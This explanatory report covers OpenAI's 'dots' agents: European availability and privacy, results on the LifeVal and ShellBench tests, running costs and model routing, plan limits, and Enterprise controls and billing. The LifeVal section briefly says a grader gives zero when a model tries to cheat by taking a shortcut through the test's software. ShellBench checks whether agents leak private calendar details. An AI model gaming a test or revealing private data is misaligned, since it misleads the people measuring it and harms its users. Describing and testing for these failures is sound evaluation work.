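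Despite the timing, the DSA designation may not explain the delay. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that talks. A dot's apartment search might fall within it, but reading an inbox or requesting a refund seems much further from web search. The DSA also can't explain why people in London and Zurich, which are outside the EU, had to wait, unless OpenAI preferred to launch across the whole region at once.

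### What is still different in Europe

Europeans have the basic dot, but not ChatGPT Wallet or the preview of text messaging, which are still US-only. It is unclear whether regulation is the reason. Both features launched in the US before dots reached Europe, and payments and phone numbers need local arrangements in any case.

Memory may also differ in Europe, because OpenAI varies the sources and controls for memory by region. A European user who can't find a memory setting described in OpenAI's instructions may not have it yet. If memory draws on fewer sources in Europe, a new dot will start with less information about its user.

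OpenAI processes European users' personal data in the US and other countries, under legal mechanisms such as standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. Some employers can choose where OpenAI keeps their data, but only through workplace plans.

If OpenAI's settings aren't enough, Europeans can use its privacy portal to request a copy of their data, have errors corrected or object to training. They can also complain to their national data protection authority. An access request could give a fuller account of what a dot has accumulated than the dot itself might.

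No data protection authority or consumer group appears to have responded publicly to dots by early December, only days after the European release. But an older criticism from the campaign group Privacy International still applies. *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's earlier promise that "you're always in control" of its agents, and warns that the data these tools collect could become a target for exploitation. OpenAI used the same promise as a heading when it launched dots. ChatGPT's settings give a dot's owner a fair amount of control, but they offer very little to the people who write to that owner.

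## How well do dots do everyday work?

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at launch, did well on most everyday tasks in OpenAI's own test. In a stricter test by outsiders, it met every requirement in about six out of ten attempts. Both tests measure how well a model does what someone asks. OpenAI also promises that dots will notice useful things without being asked, but the evidence for that is mostly a few anecdotes.

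### OpenAI's test of everyday tasks

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI published *LifeVal*, a test of how well its models do the chores people might give a personal assistant. The page mentions finding childcare, managing finances and handling government paperwork. Most of the detailed results are in its charts. 박 (2026) extracts the data behind them in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum.

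To choose the tasks, OpenAI started with surveys of how people in the US and other countries spend their days. It then asked 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with various tasks. The final test has 169 tasks, in areas such as care, health, education, household paperwork and shopping.

Many of the tasks come with strict conditions. In one, the user wants a flight from Chicago to Geneva on March 9, with no more than one stop, using the credit card points in their account. In another, the model must screen résumés for a full-time nanny and pick three candidates who know CPR, don't smoke and fit a budget of $25 to $30 an hour. These examples come from OpenAI's paper about the test, as described in 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a sensational Chinese news report.

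According to that report, the model also gets access to real ChatGPT conversations and memories. Before planning a dinner, for instance, it might have to find a peanut allergy that the user mentioned six months earlier. It then works in a test environment where it can open a browser, log in to websites, fill in forms and produce documents.

Two AI graders, both based on GPT-5.6, assess the result. One checks that the model did the job, such as buying a ticket rather than pretending to. The other looks for cheating and gives a zero if the model tried to take a shortcut through the test's software. Human experts also carry out at least three rounds of review, though it is unclear whether they review the tasks, the grades or both.

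The two accounts give different figures for the tasks tested and the people surveyed. 新智元 reports 148 tasks and a little over 3,800 people. The 148 could be types of task and the 169 individual test cases, but that wouldn't explain the different survey figures.

OpenAI published scores for five of its models. All of them ran at "xhigh", a setting that lets a model reason at length before it acts.

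| Model | Released | Average LifeVal score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Only GPT-5.2 failed tasks because it used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI has also trained its models specifically to use browsers, computers and connected apps.

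Progress then slowed, and the newer GPT-6 Astra appears to be no better than GPT-5.6 at everyday tasks overall. At the maximum setting, it scored 82.5%, compared with 82.6% for GPT-5.6, and costs about twice as much to run.

### What 80.6% means

GPT-6 Astra's score of 80.6% is an average of the grades for many attempts, not the share of tasks it finished. 박 points out that OpenAI hasn't defined these grades exactly and may give partial credit. A model that completes four out of five benefit applications might therefore get the same score as one that fills in four-fifths of every application and finishes none.

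The examples OpenAI has publicized may also be easier than the rest. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) reports scores of 93.1% for finding a preschool, 98.0% for organizing flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. If these are GPT-6 Astra's scores, all three are well above its average, so it must have done much worse on some other tasks. OpenAI hasn't published the full list, so users can't tell whether the tasks they have in mind are among the low-scoring ones.

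GPT-6 Astra's biggest remaining weakness was giving wrong information or advice, according to 新智元. Users may find these errors harder to spot than an unfinished job, since a meal plan with the wrong amount of carbohydrate, for example, looks as complete as a correct one.

OpenAI sells the product, designed the test and used its own model to grade the results. It has also used LifeVal for the past year to decide what to improve, which is sensible but means the models may do better on LifeVal than on errands that don't resemble it. Outsiders can't check, because they don't have the complete tasks, the grading code or the margins of error. They also can't run a competitor's model on the same tasks.

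The published examples are mostly about life in the US, including an application for food assistance in Texas, a home search in a Pennsylvania county and tickets for a show in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A good score on the Texas application is weak evidence that a dot could handle a German one.

LifeVal also measures what a model can do, but a dot is a model plus approval rules and other software. For example, a dot might stop twice during a booking to ask for permission. If its user is asleep, someone else could take the last table, even though the model would have booked it in the test.

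### An outside test with stricter grading

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks. The OpenClaw Foundation led the project. It develops the OpenClaw agent, so it has an interest in how agents compare, but it didn't make any of the models.

The team based its tasks on more than 10 million requests that people had made to AI assistants and agreed to share for research. Each task comes with a cluttered collection of files, typically close to 200, and some collections contain outdated records or phishing emails. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) considers this clutter one of the test's main strengths, since real workspaces are rarely as tidy as those in other tests.

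An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, including the safety requirements. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of the 12, at 62.5%, followed closely by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%.

One task shows how strict the grading is. The user wants a restaurant that every dinner guest can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows a bistro as open, but an email confirms that it is booked for a private event that evening. A Thai restaurant has a table, but at the more distant of its two branches. Together, the models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. The user had also asked for the names of the files that supported the choice, and 331 attempts failed only because they left these out.

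Someone who just wants dinner would probably count those 331 attempts as successes. Naming the files is still useful, because it lets the user check the choice without repeating the search. Most of those dinner attempts would probably have scored high on a test with partial credit, so strict grading could explain much of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% here and its 80.6% on LifeVal.

*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. This figure includes much weaker models, so GPT-6 Astra's own rate may be lower. In one task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply. A dot that handles its user's scheduling will often face this situation.

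GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks, although it was also one of the models tested. To check its grading, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of 290 decisions without seeing the model's grades.

ShellBench didn't include dots. It ran the models in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes action, and GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 55.4% to 65.3% depending on the harness. The difference can be much larger on a single task. In the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement except naming its sources in eight of nine attempts in Codex, but in one of nine in OpenClaw. A dot has its own harness, and there appears to be no comparable public score for it.

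The agents in ShellBench also worked through commands and app connections rather than by clicking around websites. The closest figure for that kind of clicking comes from OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes a task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Forty minutes is a long time for a user to watch a screen, but it matters less if a dot does the job overnight.

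### What reviewers asked their dots to do

Newton's test for Platformer offers the most specific account of dots doing real work. According to the summary in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, Newton's dot, named Kicker, did the following:

- It declined a radio show request that conflicted with Newton's schedule.
- It drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy.
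- It answered questions from a bookkeeper.
- It helped fill out an insurance broker's document, which meant finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.
- It drafted a meeting agenda from the transcript of a team meeting.
- It emailed Newton's speaking agent, with permission, about a scheduling conflict.

The insurance document is the most impressive item because the information was in several places. Newton estimated that the dot did about two hours of work in return for 15 minutes of effort, and was more impressed with dots than with the other agents.

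A reviewer made this estimate after limited testing, in an account published on launch day, so it couldn't include time spent later correcting mistakes, such as a wrong figure in the insurance document. The tasks were also mostly office work for someone who runs a small business, which makes the estimate a weaker guide to grocery orders or school forms.

Voorhees used a dot named Puck more and more over its first few days. The clearest failures in Voorhees's account, such as the inability to search the conversation, were in the product around the model. Voorhees did not complain about requests for permission.

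The newsletter Every reviewed GPT-6 Astra in September, before dots launched. The preview of its review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, praises the model's writing and designs, and reports that Every's Dan Shipper was enthusiastic about how it operates software. But Claude Fable 5.1 did better on the complicated apps the reviewers tested, and GPT-6 Astra tended to add unnecessary text and interface elements. A dot with the same habit might add an unrequested sentence to an email, so it's worth reading drafts before they go out.

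Reviewers may not have noticed messages that their dots missed. The summary of Newton's test doesn't mention any comparison with the inbox, so the lack of reported misses is weak evidence that dots catch everything important.

### Noticing something useful unasked

Proactive help requires a different skill. A user who asks for a cheaper internet plan has already decided that the bill is a problem. Without a request, the dot has to decide what deserves attention, whether the user already knows about it, and whether it is worth an interruption.

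Ortiz, the former skeptic, gives the strongest endorsement, writing that the dot's unprompted observations "honestly amazed me". But the article doesn't describe any of them, so readers can't judge whether the dot caught an expensive mistake or just made a clever connection.

The forgotten invoice described earlier is more concrete, because the dot found money its user had failed to ask for. Newton's two scheduling conflicts might belong here too, but the summary doesn't make clear whether the dot spotted them by itself or Newton told it to look.

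Tests of proactive help are less encouraging. *We gave frontier LLMs your daily interaction history*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan's LongCat AI team, describes VitaBench 2.0, which tests whether agents can learn a user's changing preferences from a long record of everyday interactions and use them to help. Leading models scored below 0.5, and giving them a memory made the results worse. The test didn't cover dots, whose memory may work better.

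Memory could hurt an assistant's performance because a large memory contains old and irrelevant facts that can mislead the model. Models may also struggle to find the facts they need. 新智元 reports that LifeVal scores dropped sharply when OpenAI removed the extra background it had supplied with each task, which suggests that the models use a relevant fact well when given it but have trouble finding it in a long history. Until there is better evidence, it is safer for users to repeat important details in the request, even if they have told ChatGPT before.

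A proactive dot can err by interrupting with something useless or by staying silent about something important. Making it more cautious reduces useless interruptions but usually makes it stay silent about important things more often.

How much time an unwanted interruption wastes depends on what the user is doing. If a useful message saves ten minutes and a useless one wastes one minute, the dot saves time overall when more than one message in 11 is useful. If each useless message wastes five minutes because the user loses their train of thought, more than one in three has to be useful. These numbers are illustrative, and there appear to be no published figures on how many of a dot's unprompted messages users find useful.

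A few valuable messages can still make up for many useless ones. If a dot points out a $300 refund, its user may forgive a month of trivial suggestions. But a user who has already lost patience and turned off notifications would miss the refund.

Over two weeks, users can measure how often a dot interrupts them for no good reason by marking each unprompted message as useful or not. They can then search their inbox and calendar for anything it should have raised but didn't.

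### Who has tested dots so far

Newton, Voorhees and Ortiz are technology journalists and are probably better than most people at giving an AI system clear instructions and recognizing its mistakes. All three also tried dots before the general release on Plus, so there is little independent evidence yet about how dots work for typical subscribers.

The product has also changed since the first reviews. Newton and Voorhees wrote within days of the launch, when dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI introduced a system that sends different tasks to different models, and that some tasks began to run on GPT-6.1 Terra, which uses less computing power. Ortiz's account appeared in December but doesn't give the date of the dot's observations, so it is unclear which models produced them.

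Neither ShellBench nor OpenAI's November charts for LifeVal include GPT-6.1 Terra, and its performance is hard to infer from ShellBench's results for two other cheaper OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.1 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra, but the smaller GPT-6 Luna passed only 18.8% of its attempts. Users may not notice any difference if OpenAI sends only easy tasks to weaker models, but they would if it mistook a hard task, such as Newton's insurance document, for an easy one.

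OpenAI says dots have improved since the launch, but it does not appear to have published a success rate for dots themselves.

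## Why could OpenAI include dots in a $20 plan?

OpenAI says it can offer dots on Plus because its models now need less computing power to do the same work. This is plausible, since dots first ran on the company's most expensive model and can now send some tasks to cheaper ones. But OpenAI hasn't published what a dot costs to run, and it had commercial reasons to reach more people even if some dots lose money.

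### Why an agent costs more than a chat

When someone asks a chatbot a simple question, the model reads the conversation and writes one reply. An agent may run the model dozens of times for a single errand. It reads a page, decides what to click, reads the next page and so on, and at each step the model has to process much of what came before. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that people who use agents heavily can therefore raise a company's costs without paying it more.

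A dot's work between conversations often turns up nothing. For example, a dot has to read the apartment listings to find out that there are no new ones, so a month in which it finds nothing can cost OpenAI about as much as a month in which it finds three good apartments. OpenAI also has to pay for each dot's cloud computer.

The table gives a rough idea of the difference. The token prices are what OpenAI charges outside developers, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. "Cached" text is text the model has processed recently, which OpenAI can reuse at a discount. The three examples are invented:

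- The chat reply involves 2,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing.
- The errand takes 30 steps. At each step, the model rereads 40,000 cached tokens, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 500.
- The watch checks one website every hour for 30 days, reading 10,000 new tokens and writing 100 each time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens read | $10 | $2 | $0.10 |
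| Price of a million cached tokens read | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Price of a million tokens written | $50 | $10 | $0.50 |
| Invented chat reply | 4.5 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Invented errand | $2.55 | $0.39 | $0.03 |
| Invented hourly watch | $75.60 | $15.12 | $0.76 |

On GPT-6 Astra, the errand costs about 57 times as much as the chat reply. The real gap at launch was probably larger, because dots used Astra while ordinary Plus chats soon moved to GPT-6 Sol, whose standard token prices are a fifth of Astra's.

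The hourly watch on Astra would cost almost four times the price of a Plus subscription. OpenAI very likely avoids this cost. Ordinary software can check whether a page has changed and run a model only when it has. A small model could also do the checking, although there is no sign that dots use Luna, which failed most of its attempts in ShellBench.

OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges developers, so these amounts are useful mainly for comparing the costs of different kinds of work.

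### What Fry and Musk said about costs

On November 2, Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters at a dinner in New York that dots were "on the compute heavy side". Forlini (2026) wrote in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that bringing dots to a mass audience would take a breakthrough in efficiency. Fry expected one and thought costs would fall rapidly even as the models improved.

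The day before, Elon Musk had been blunter about the cost of Grok Bot, the personal agent from his company SpaceX. When a customer who had used up their allowance four days early asked for a reset, Musk replied on X that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". Forlini took this to mean that SpaceX was cutting the computing power available to each user, so people reached their limits sooner.

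Grok Bot's popularity was part of the problem. Osmonbekov reports that it had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, double the September number, and that Musk told analysts usage per user was rising each week. SpaceX also rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, and it can't rent out the capacity that Grok Bot uses.

Meta has a similar problem with Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that Muse was costly to run and that the company expected to make its computing ten times more efficient within a year.

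Neither company's experience shows what a dot costs, because the models and limits are different. But Grok Bot's users were paying customers, so Musk's remark is a useful warning that subscriptions don't necessarily cover an agent's cost.

### From GPT-6 Astra to cheaper models

OpenAI changed the models behind dots in the two months before the Plus release.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Use in dots |
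|---|---|---|
| September 29 | GPT-6 Astra | Ran all tasks at launch |
| November 3 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Began to take some tasks under a new routing system |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Probably takes some tasks, though OpenAI announced it only for ChatGPT Work, Codex and developers |

Terra became available in Work and Codex on October 26, about a week before OpenAI announced the routing system for dots. Model routing sends each task to a cheaper or stronger model depending on its difficulty. Forlini gives no figure for how much computing power Terra saves.

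OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks, as measured by LifeVal, the company's own test. The main reason to think that dots use GPT-6.2 Sol is that Forlini reports this figure alongside OpenAI's explanation for the Plus release.

The one-seventh figure is plausible. In the hypothetical errand above, the older GPT-6.1 Sol already costs 15% as much as Astra, largely because its cached text is cheap. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol also needs fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

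There is also some outside evidence, though it is for the older model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.1 Sol one point below GPT-6 Astra on its index, at less than a quarter of the cost per task.

OpenAI wastes money if the routing system sends an easy task to Astra, but sending a hard task to a cheaper model can add little to its costs. Suppose OpenAI tries every task on a model that costs one-seventh as much as Astra, and half the tasks fail and have to run again on Astra. The average cost is still only about 64% of what it would be if every task went straight to Astra. A failed task runs again only if something detects the failure. Otherwise, the user gets the bad result and OpenAI saves the cost of the second run.

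### How much routing could save

OpenAI hasn't said what share of dots' tasks it has moved to cheaper models. Suppose a dot does 100 tasks that each cost $1 on GPT-6 Astra, and 60 of them move to a model that costs one-seventh as much. The total cost would fall from $100 to about $49.

- The 40 tasks that stay on Astra cost $40.
- The 60 tasks that move cost about $8.57.
- The total is $48.57, or about 49% of the original $100.

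The 40 remaining Astra tasks now account for more than four-fifths of the bill, so the average stays above 14%. The average depends heavily on the share of tasks that moves.

| Share of tasks moved | Average cost compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 30% | 74% |
| 60% | 49% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 93% | 20% |
| 100% | 14% |

This assumes that all tasks cost the same before routing, which probably makes routing look better than it is. A routing system moves the easier tasks, which tend to be cheaper already. If the 60 tasks that move accounted for only 30% of the original spending, the average cost would fall to 74% of the original, as in the first row.

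Plus costs a fifth as much as the cheapest Pro plan, but OpenAI doesn't need routing to reduce the average cost of a task by the same proportion. Pro includes much more use of Work and Codex, and OpenAI can keep the cost of a Plus subscriber's dot down by limiting how much it does. To cut the average cost to a fifth, routing alone would have to move about 93% of equally costly tasks.

Cheaper tasks also don't guarantee lower total spending. If the average cost drops to 49% but people give their dots twice as much to do, OpenAI spends about 97% of what it did before. Dots will probably get busier, since OpenAI plans to give them email addresses and let them join meetings.

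The price gap is also a poor guide to revenue. Someone who already had Plus now gets a dot without paying more. Someone who subscribes because of dots brings in $20 a month. A Pro subscriber who wanted only the dot can now downgrade from the $100 plan to Plus, which would cost OpenAI $80 a month, as much as four new Plus subscribers bring in.

OpenAI has not published the full cost of an average subscriber's dot, including the cloud computer, or how much revenue dots add. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether dots are profitable, even with the one-seventh figure and the fivefold price gap.

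### Limits on the personal plans

On October 29, near the end of dots' first month outside the plan allowances, OpenAI product executive Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the company would continue "offering extended limits for dots for now" and that dots would still have their own allowance (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

OpenAI hasn't published the size of these limits, so subscribers can't compare how much a dot will do on each plan. The information about Work and Codex is better.

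| Plan | Limit on the dot | Included use of Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | Temporarily raised; no published number | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| Pro 100 | Temporarily raised; no published number | No five-hour limit at present; twice its earlier allowance |
| Pro 200 | Temporarily raised; no published number | No five-hour limit at present; more than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | Temporarily raised; no published number | No five-hour limit at present; the largest allowance |

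Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans in October, but OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains that on Pro 200, only subscribers whose allowance had recently been reduced got twice as much. Other Pro 200 subscribers kept the same allowance. OpenAI did not increase the Work and Codex allowance for Plus.

Any job a dot hands to Codex or ChatGPT Work counts toward these allowances at the normal rate. According to OpenAI, Work and Codex share an allowance with ChatGPT's tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so a dot's coding project can leave its user with less for spreadsheets.

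OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* gives estimates of how many messages a Plus subscriber can send in five hours when the work runs on their own computer:

- 5 to 45 with GPT-6 Astra
- 15 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol
- 15 to 150 with GPT-6 Sol
- 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna

The ranges are wide because one message can start anything from a small correction to hours of work. For jobs that don't need the strongest model, a user could get roughly three times as much done by choosing GPT-6.1 Sol over Astra. Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, which isn't worthwhile for a job that runs while the user is asleep.

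Eligible subscribers who use up their allowance can buy credits for Codex, Work and ChatGPT's Office tools. OpenAI doesn't list dots among the features that accept credits. Credits should therefore help with a job the dot has passed to Codex, but a subscriber who reaches the dot's own limit probably has to wait for it to reset.

From December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers will have one allowance for both ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Quick "Instant" chats won't count toward it. OpenAI expects most people to wait for a reset no more often than before, but the TechRadar headline *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* suggests that some Plus users have found their new limits tight.

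OpenAI hasn't explained how dots will fit into this system when the temporary increase ends. Dots might keep a separate allowance. If they use the shared one, a dot that checks websites overnight could leave its user with less for their own work in the morning, so it would make sense to remove any watch that is no longer useful.

### How much of the explanation is efficiency?

Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. In September, before dots launched, it cut the developer prices of its cheaper models by at least half and credited better caching and more efficient ways of running them. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that these models also scored better than the ones they replaced. Companies can cut prices for competitive reasons, but the routing system and GPT-6.2 followed within two months, and both give OpenAI a way to spend less on each task.

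"Breakthrough" may be too strong a word. It comes from Forlini's account of what a wider release would require. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told reporters only that the research team was making "incredible progress" on the models' capability and token efficiency, which suggests a series of improvements more than one sudden advance.

The timing also suggests that OpenAI was already preparing the Plus release when Fry described dots as compute-heavy. Engadget reported on November 20 that some Plus subscribers were testing dots, less than three weeks after the dinner and three days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2. OpenAI probably planned the release expecting costs to fall, though this is an inference from the dates.

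Competition gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, since Muse can watch eBay listings and flag missed emails for free, as Keverenge notes. A $100 entry price made dots hard to sell to anyone who wanted that kind of help. People also have less reason to switch once an assistant has learned how they work, so it may be worth losing money on new users for a while.

OpenAI's finances are harder to interpret. Forlini cites a report in The Information that the company expects to spend $45 billion more in cash than it takes in this year, a larger gap than it had planned. That total covers everything OpenAI does, and there is no public figure for how much of it goes to dots.

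OpenAI has also had trouble raising money. In early November, Forlini reported that its latest funding round had brought in $11 billion against a target of $30 billion. A month later, Forlini cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to reach a $20 billion target after lowering both the amount it sought and its valuation. The smaller target is probably a revision of the earlier one, but the two articles don't make this clear.

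The financial reports don't show that money troubles caused the release. A company short of cash has good reason to show investors that its subscriber numbers are growing, but also not to give millions of people an expensive feature at no extra charge. The reports do make it less likely that OpenAI could afford to lose large amounts on dots for long.

A shortage of computing power could be a problem even if OpenAI has enough money. Musk told analysts that customers were renewing contracts for SpaceX's data centers at higher prices. If OpenAI faces similar increases, some of the savings from better models will go toward more expensive hardware. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, may eventually help, but the company doesn't plan to scale up production until 2027.

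Most likely, efficiency made it affordable to include dots in Plus within limits, and competition from Muse influenced the timing and OpenAI's decision not to charge extra. What happens to the limits will be better evidence than the announcement was. OpenAI's efficiency explanation will look stronger if it can keep them generous once Plus subscribers are using dots heavily. If it cuts them sharply, as SpaceX appears to have done with Grok Bot, the December terms will look more like an introductory offer.

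## How do employers control and pay for dots?

A dot in a workplace account does the same kinds of work as a personal one, but the employer decides who can have it and which company apps it can use. OpenAI will start charging Enterprise customers for dots on January 14, 2027, while Plus and Pro subscribers currently pay nothing extra.

### When dots switched on and when charges begin

| Date | What changes for Enterprise customers |
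|---|---|
| September 29, 2026 | The beta opens, and administrators can turn dots on |
| November 4, 2026 | A two-week "admin preview" begins, with dots still off by default |
| November 18, 2026 | Members of eligible workspaces can create dots, unless an administrator has opted out |
| January 13, 2027 | Last day without a fee |
| January 14, 2027 | OpenAI starts charging |

The November dates also apply to Edu and Healthcare workspaces.

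Ortiz's mistaken January date for turning dots on by default may come from a late change of plan. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) reported on November 6 that OpenAI would turn dots on and start charging for them on the same day. OpenAI then postponed only the charges. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) compares OpenAI's help page on November 16 and November 19, and both versions give the same date for the default.

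OpenAI's December announcement, as quoted in らぼまる's *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026), offers Enterprise teams free use through January 13 so that they can evaluate dots and decide what controls they need. 东方财富网's *OpenAI表示：ChatGPT Enterprise版Dots服务将提供免费试用 试用期截至2027年1月13日* (2026) also gives January 14 as the first day of billing. It is less clear whether Edu and Healthcare customers will start paying then, because the current wording about free use mentions only Enterprise.

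### What the employer will pay for

OpenAI plans to charge Enterprise customers flat rates that depend on the type of work a dot does. Until mid-November, it also offered "scaled consumption", which presumably meant paying for the amount of computing a dot used, but Digital Matters found that this option was gone by November 19. OpenAI had not published any dollar rates by then, so a company would have to ask its sales representative for them.

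The charges will apply to "all enabled dots", which probably means dots that employees have created, since giving people access doesn't create a dot for each of them. A company with 5,000 employees and 200 dots should still get this reading confirmed in writing before January.

If a dot hands a job to ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI bills that work separately at its standard rates. For example, if the flat rate for investigating a bug were $3 and Codex then used $4 of computing to repair it, the employer would pay $7. A harder repair might use $40 of computing, for a total of $43, so the flat rate makes only part of the cost predictable. The free period doesn't cover Codex work, which employers already pay for.

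How the employer pays for that delegated work depends on its contract. Some Enterprise customers buy credits, while others pay in dollars for the tokens they use, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says that in either case, administrators can set a monthly limit for each person and a spending cap for the whole workspace. These limits should cover work that a dot passes to Codex, but they may not cover the dot's own flat rates, so a company with a tight budget should check.

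Smaller companies on the Business plan pay per seat, and both Standard and Premium seats include a dot. The January billing date applies to Enterprise.

### Which workspaces can use dots

Dots are not available to workspaces with data residency or inference residency in the United Arab Emirates. Data residency is where OpenAI stores an organization's information, and inference residency is where the model runs. Part of the reason may be that GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models behind dots, doesn't support inference residency in the UAE. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* explain that Terra's restriction depends on where the model runs, not on where the user is. If the same is true of dots, an employee in Dubai could have one as long as the employer's workspace uses another region.

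An organization's encryption requirements can also affect whether it qualifies, OpenAI warns, as can its other workspace settings.

In the US, a hospital generally needs a business associate agreement (BAA) before another company can handle its patients' health information. OpenAI's BAA doesn't cover every ChatGPT feature, and dots may not be covered even though they are on by default. OpenAI tells healthcare organizations and other customers with regulated workspaces to review its list of eligible products before using dots.

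Memory is one likely problem. In Healthcare and regulated workspaces, the "improved memory" feature is off by default and isn't covered by the BAA, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*. OpenAI tells people not to enter patients' health information when they use it. A clinic that turned on improved memory to make its dots more useful would have to make sure staff followed that rule, which would be hard with a dot that reads a clinical inbox.

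### What an administrator can allow or block

The main switch, "Use dots", is under Workspace settings > Permissions & roles > Permissions > Workspace default > Workspace capabilities, according to Digital Matters. An administrator can turn dots off for everyone or use custom roles to give them to particular groups.

If one of a member's roles grants access to dots, the member may have access even when another role turns it off. For example, if a company blocks dots for contractors but allows them for engineers, someone with both roles could probably create one. OpenAI advises administrators to review people's actual permissions before and after the November change.

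Administrators can also limit what dots do without blocking them altogether. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists computer capabilities, connected apps and messaging among the things they can manage. The table shows some of the more specific controls. Most are general ChatGPT settings, but they should limit dots too, because dots work through the same plugins.

| Control | What an administrator can do | Possible use |
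|---|---|---|
| Access to dots | Allow or block them by role | Start with one department |
| Plugins | Make each one available, install it for people or disable it, by role | Give the accounting plugin only to the finance team |
| App actions | Restrict what ChatGPT can do in an app or require approval | Let dots read customer records but not change them |
| Content controls | Limit what ChatGPT can use from Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook | Exclude emails labeled confidential |

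The content controls are especially relevant to proactive research. Read-only access stops a dot from changing a salary spreadsheet, but the dot could still read everyone's pay if its user can open the file. Google or Microsoft permissions still apply, so a company that has shared files carelessly should fix those permissions first.

Administrators may also want to check the setting for scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work that start when something happens in an app. OpenAI keeps these tasks off by default in Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, even though dots are now on. It is unclear whether the setting affects dots, so turning it off may not stop a dot from reacting to a new message.

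### What the employer can see

Employers can probably read what employees write to a workplace dot. OpenAI's Compliance Platform gives organizations audit and compliance data, including logs of conversation messages. Since October, employees have been able to hide a chat behind a four-digit PIN, but OpenAI still includes locked chats in the logs, and the employer's retention policies still apply to them. OpenAI's general documentation doesn't mention conversations with dots, but the logs probably include them.

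Managers can also get each person's usage figures through workspace analytics. Even without conversation text, the figures could show that one employee uses ChatGPT far more than the rest of the team.

It is less clear how much of a dot's work an employer can see. A dot might open 40 web pages, copy figures into a spreadsheet and discard two drafts before it writes a short message. The logs would probably include the message but might omit the pages and drafts. A company that needs a complete record, for instance to explain a payment to an auditor, should check what the logs contain after a harmless task before relying on them.

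Some employers require people who use a work email address for a personal ChatGPT account to move that account's personal workspace into the company's or deactivate it. If the employer has verified its internet domain, OpenAI gives them seven days to do this, and they can export their conversations during that time. It is unclear what happens to a personal dot in such a move.

### Slack, Teams and specialist dots

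Employees can message their dots in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Dots are easy to confuse with @ChatGPT, a similar feature that OpenAI made available to Enterprise customers in both apps on the day it launched dots. An administrator sets up @ChatGPT for the organization, and people mention it in a channel to ask a question or get help with a draft.

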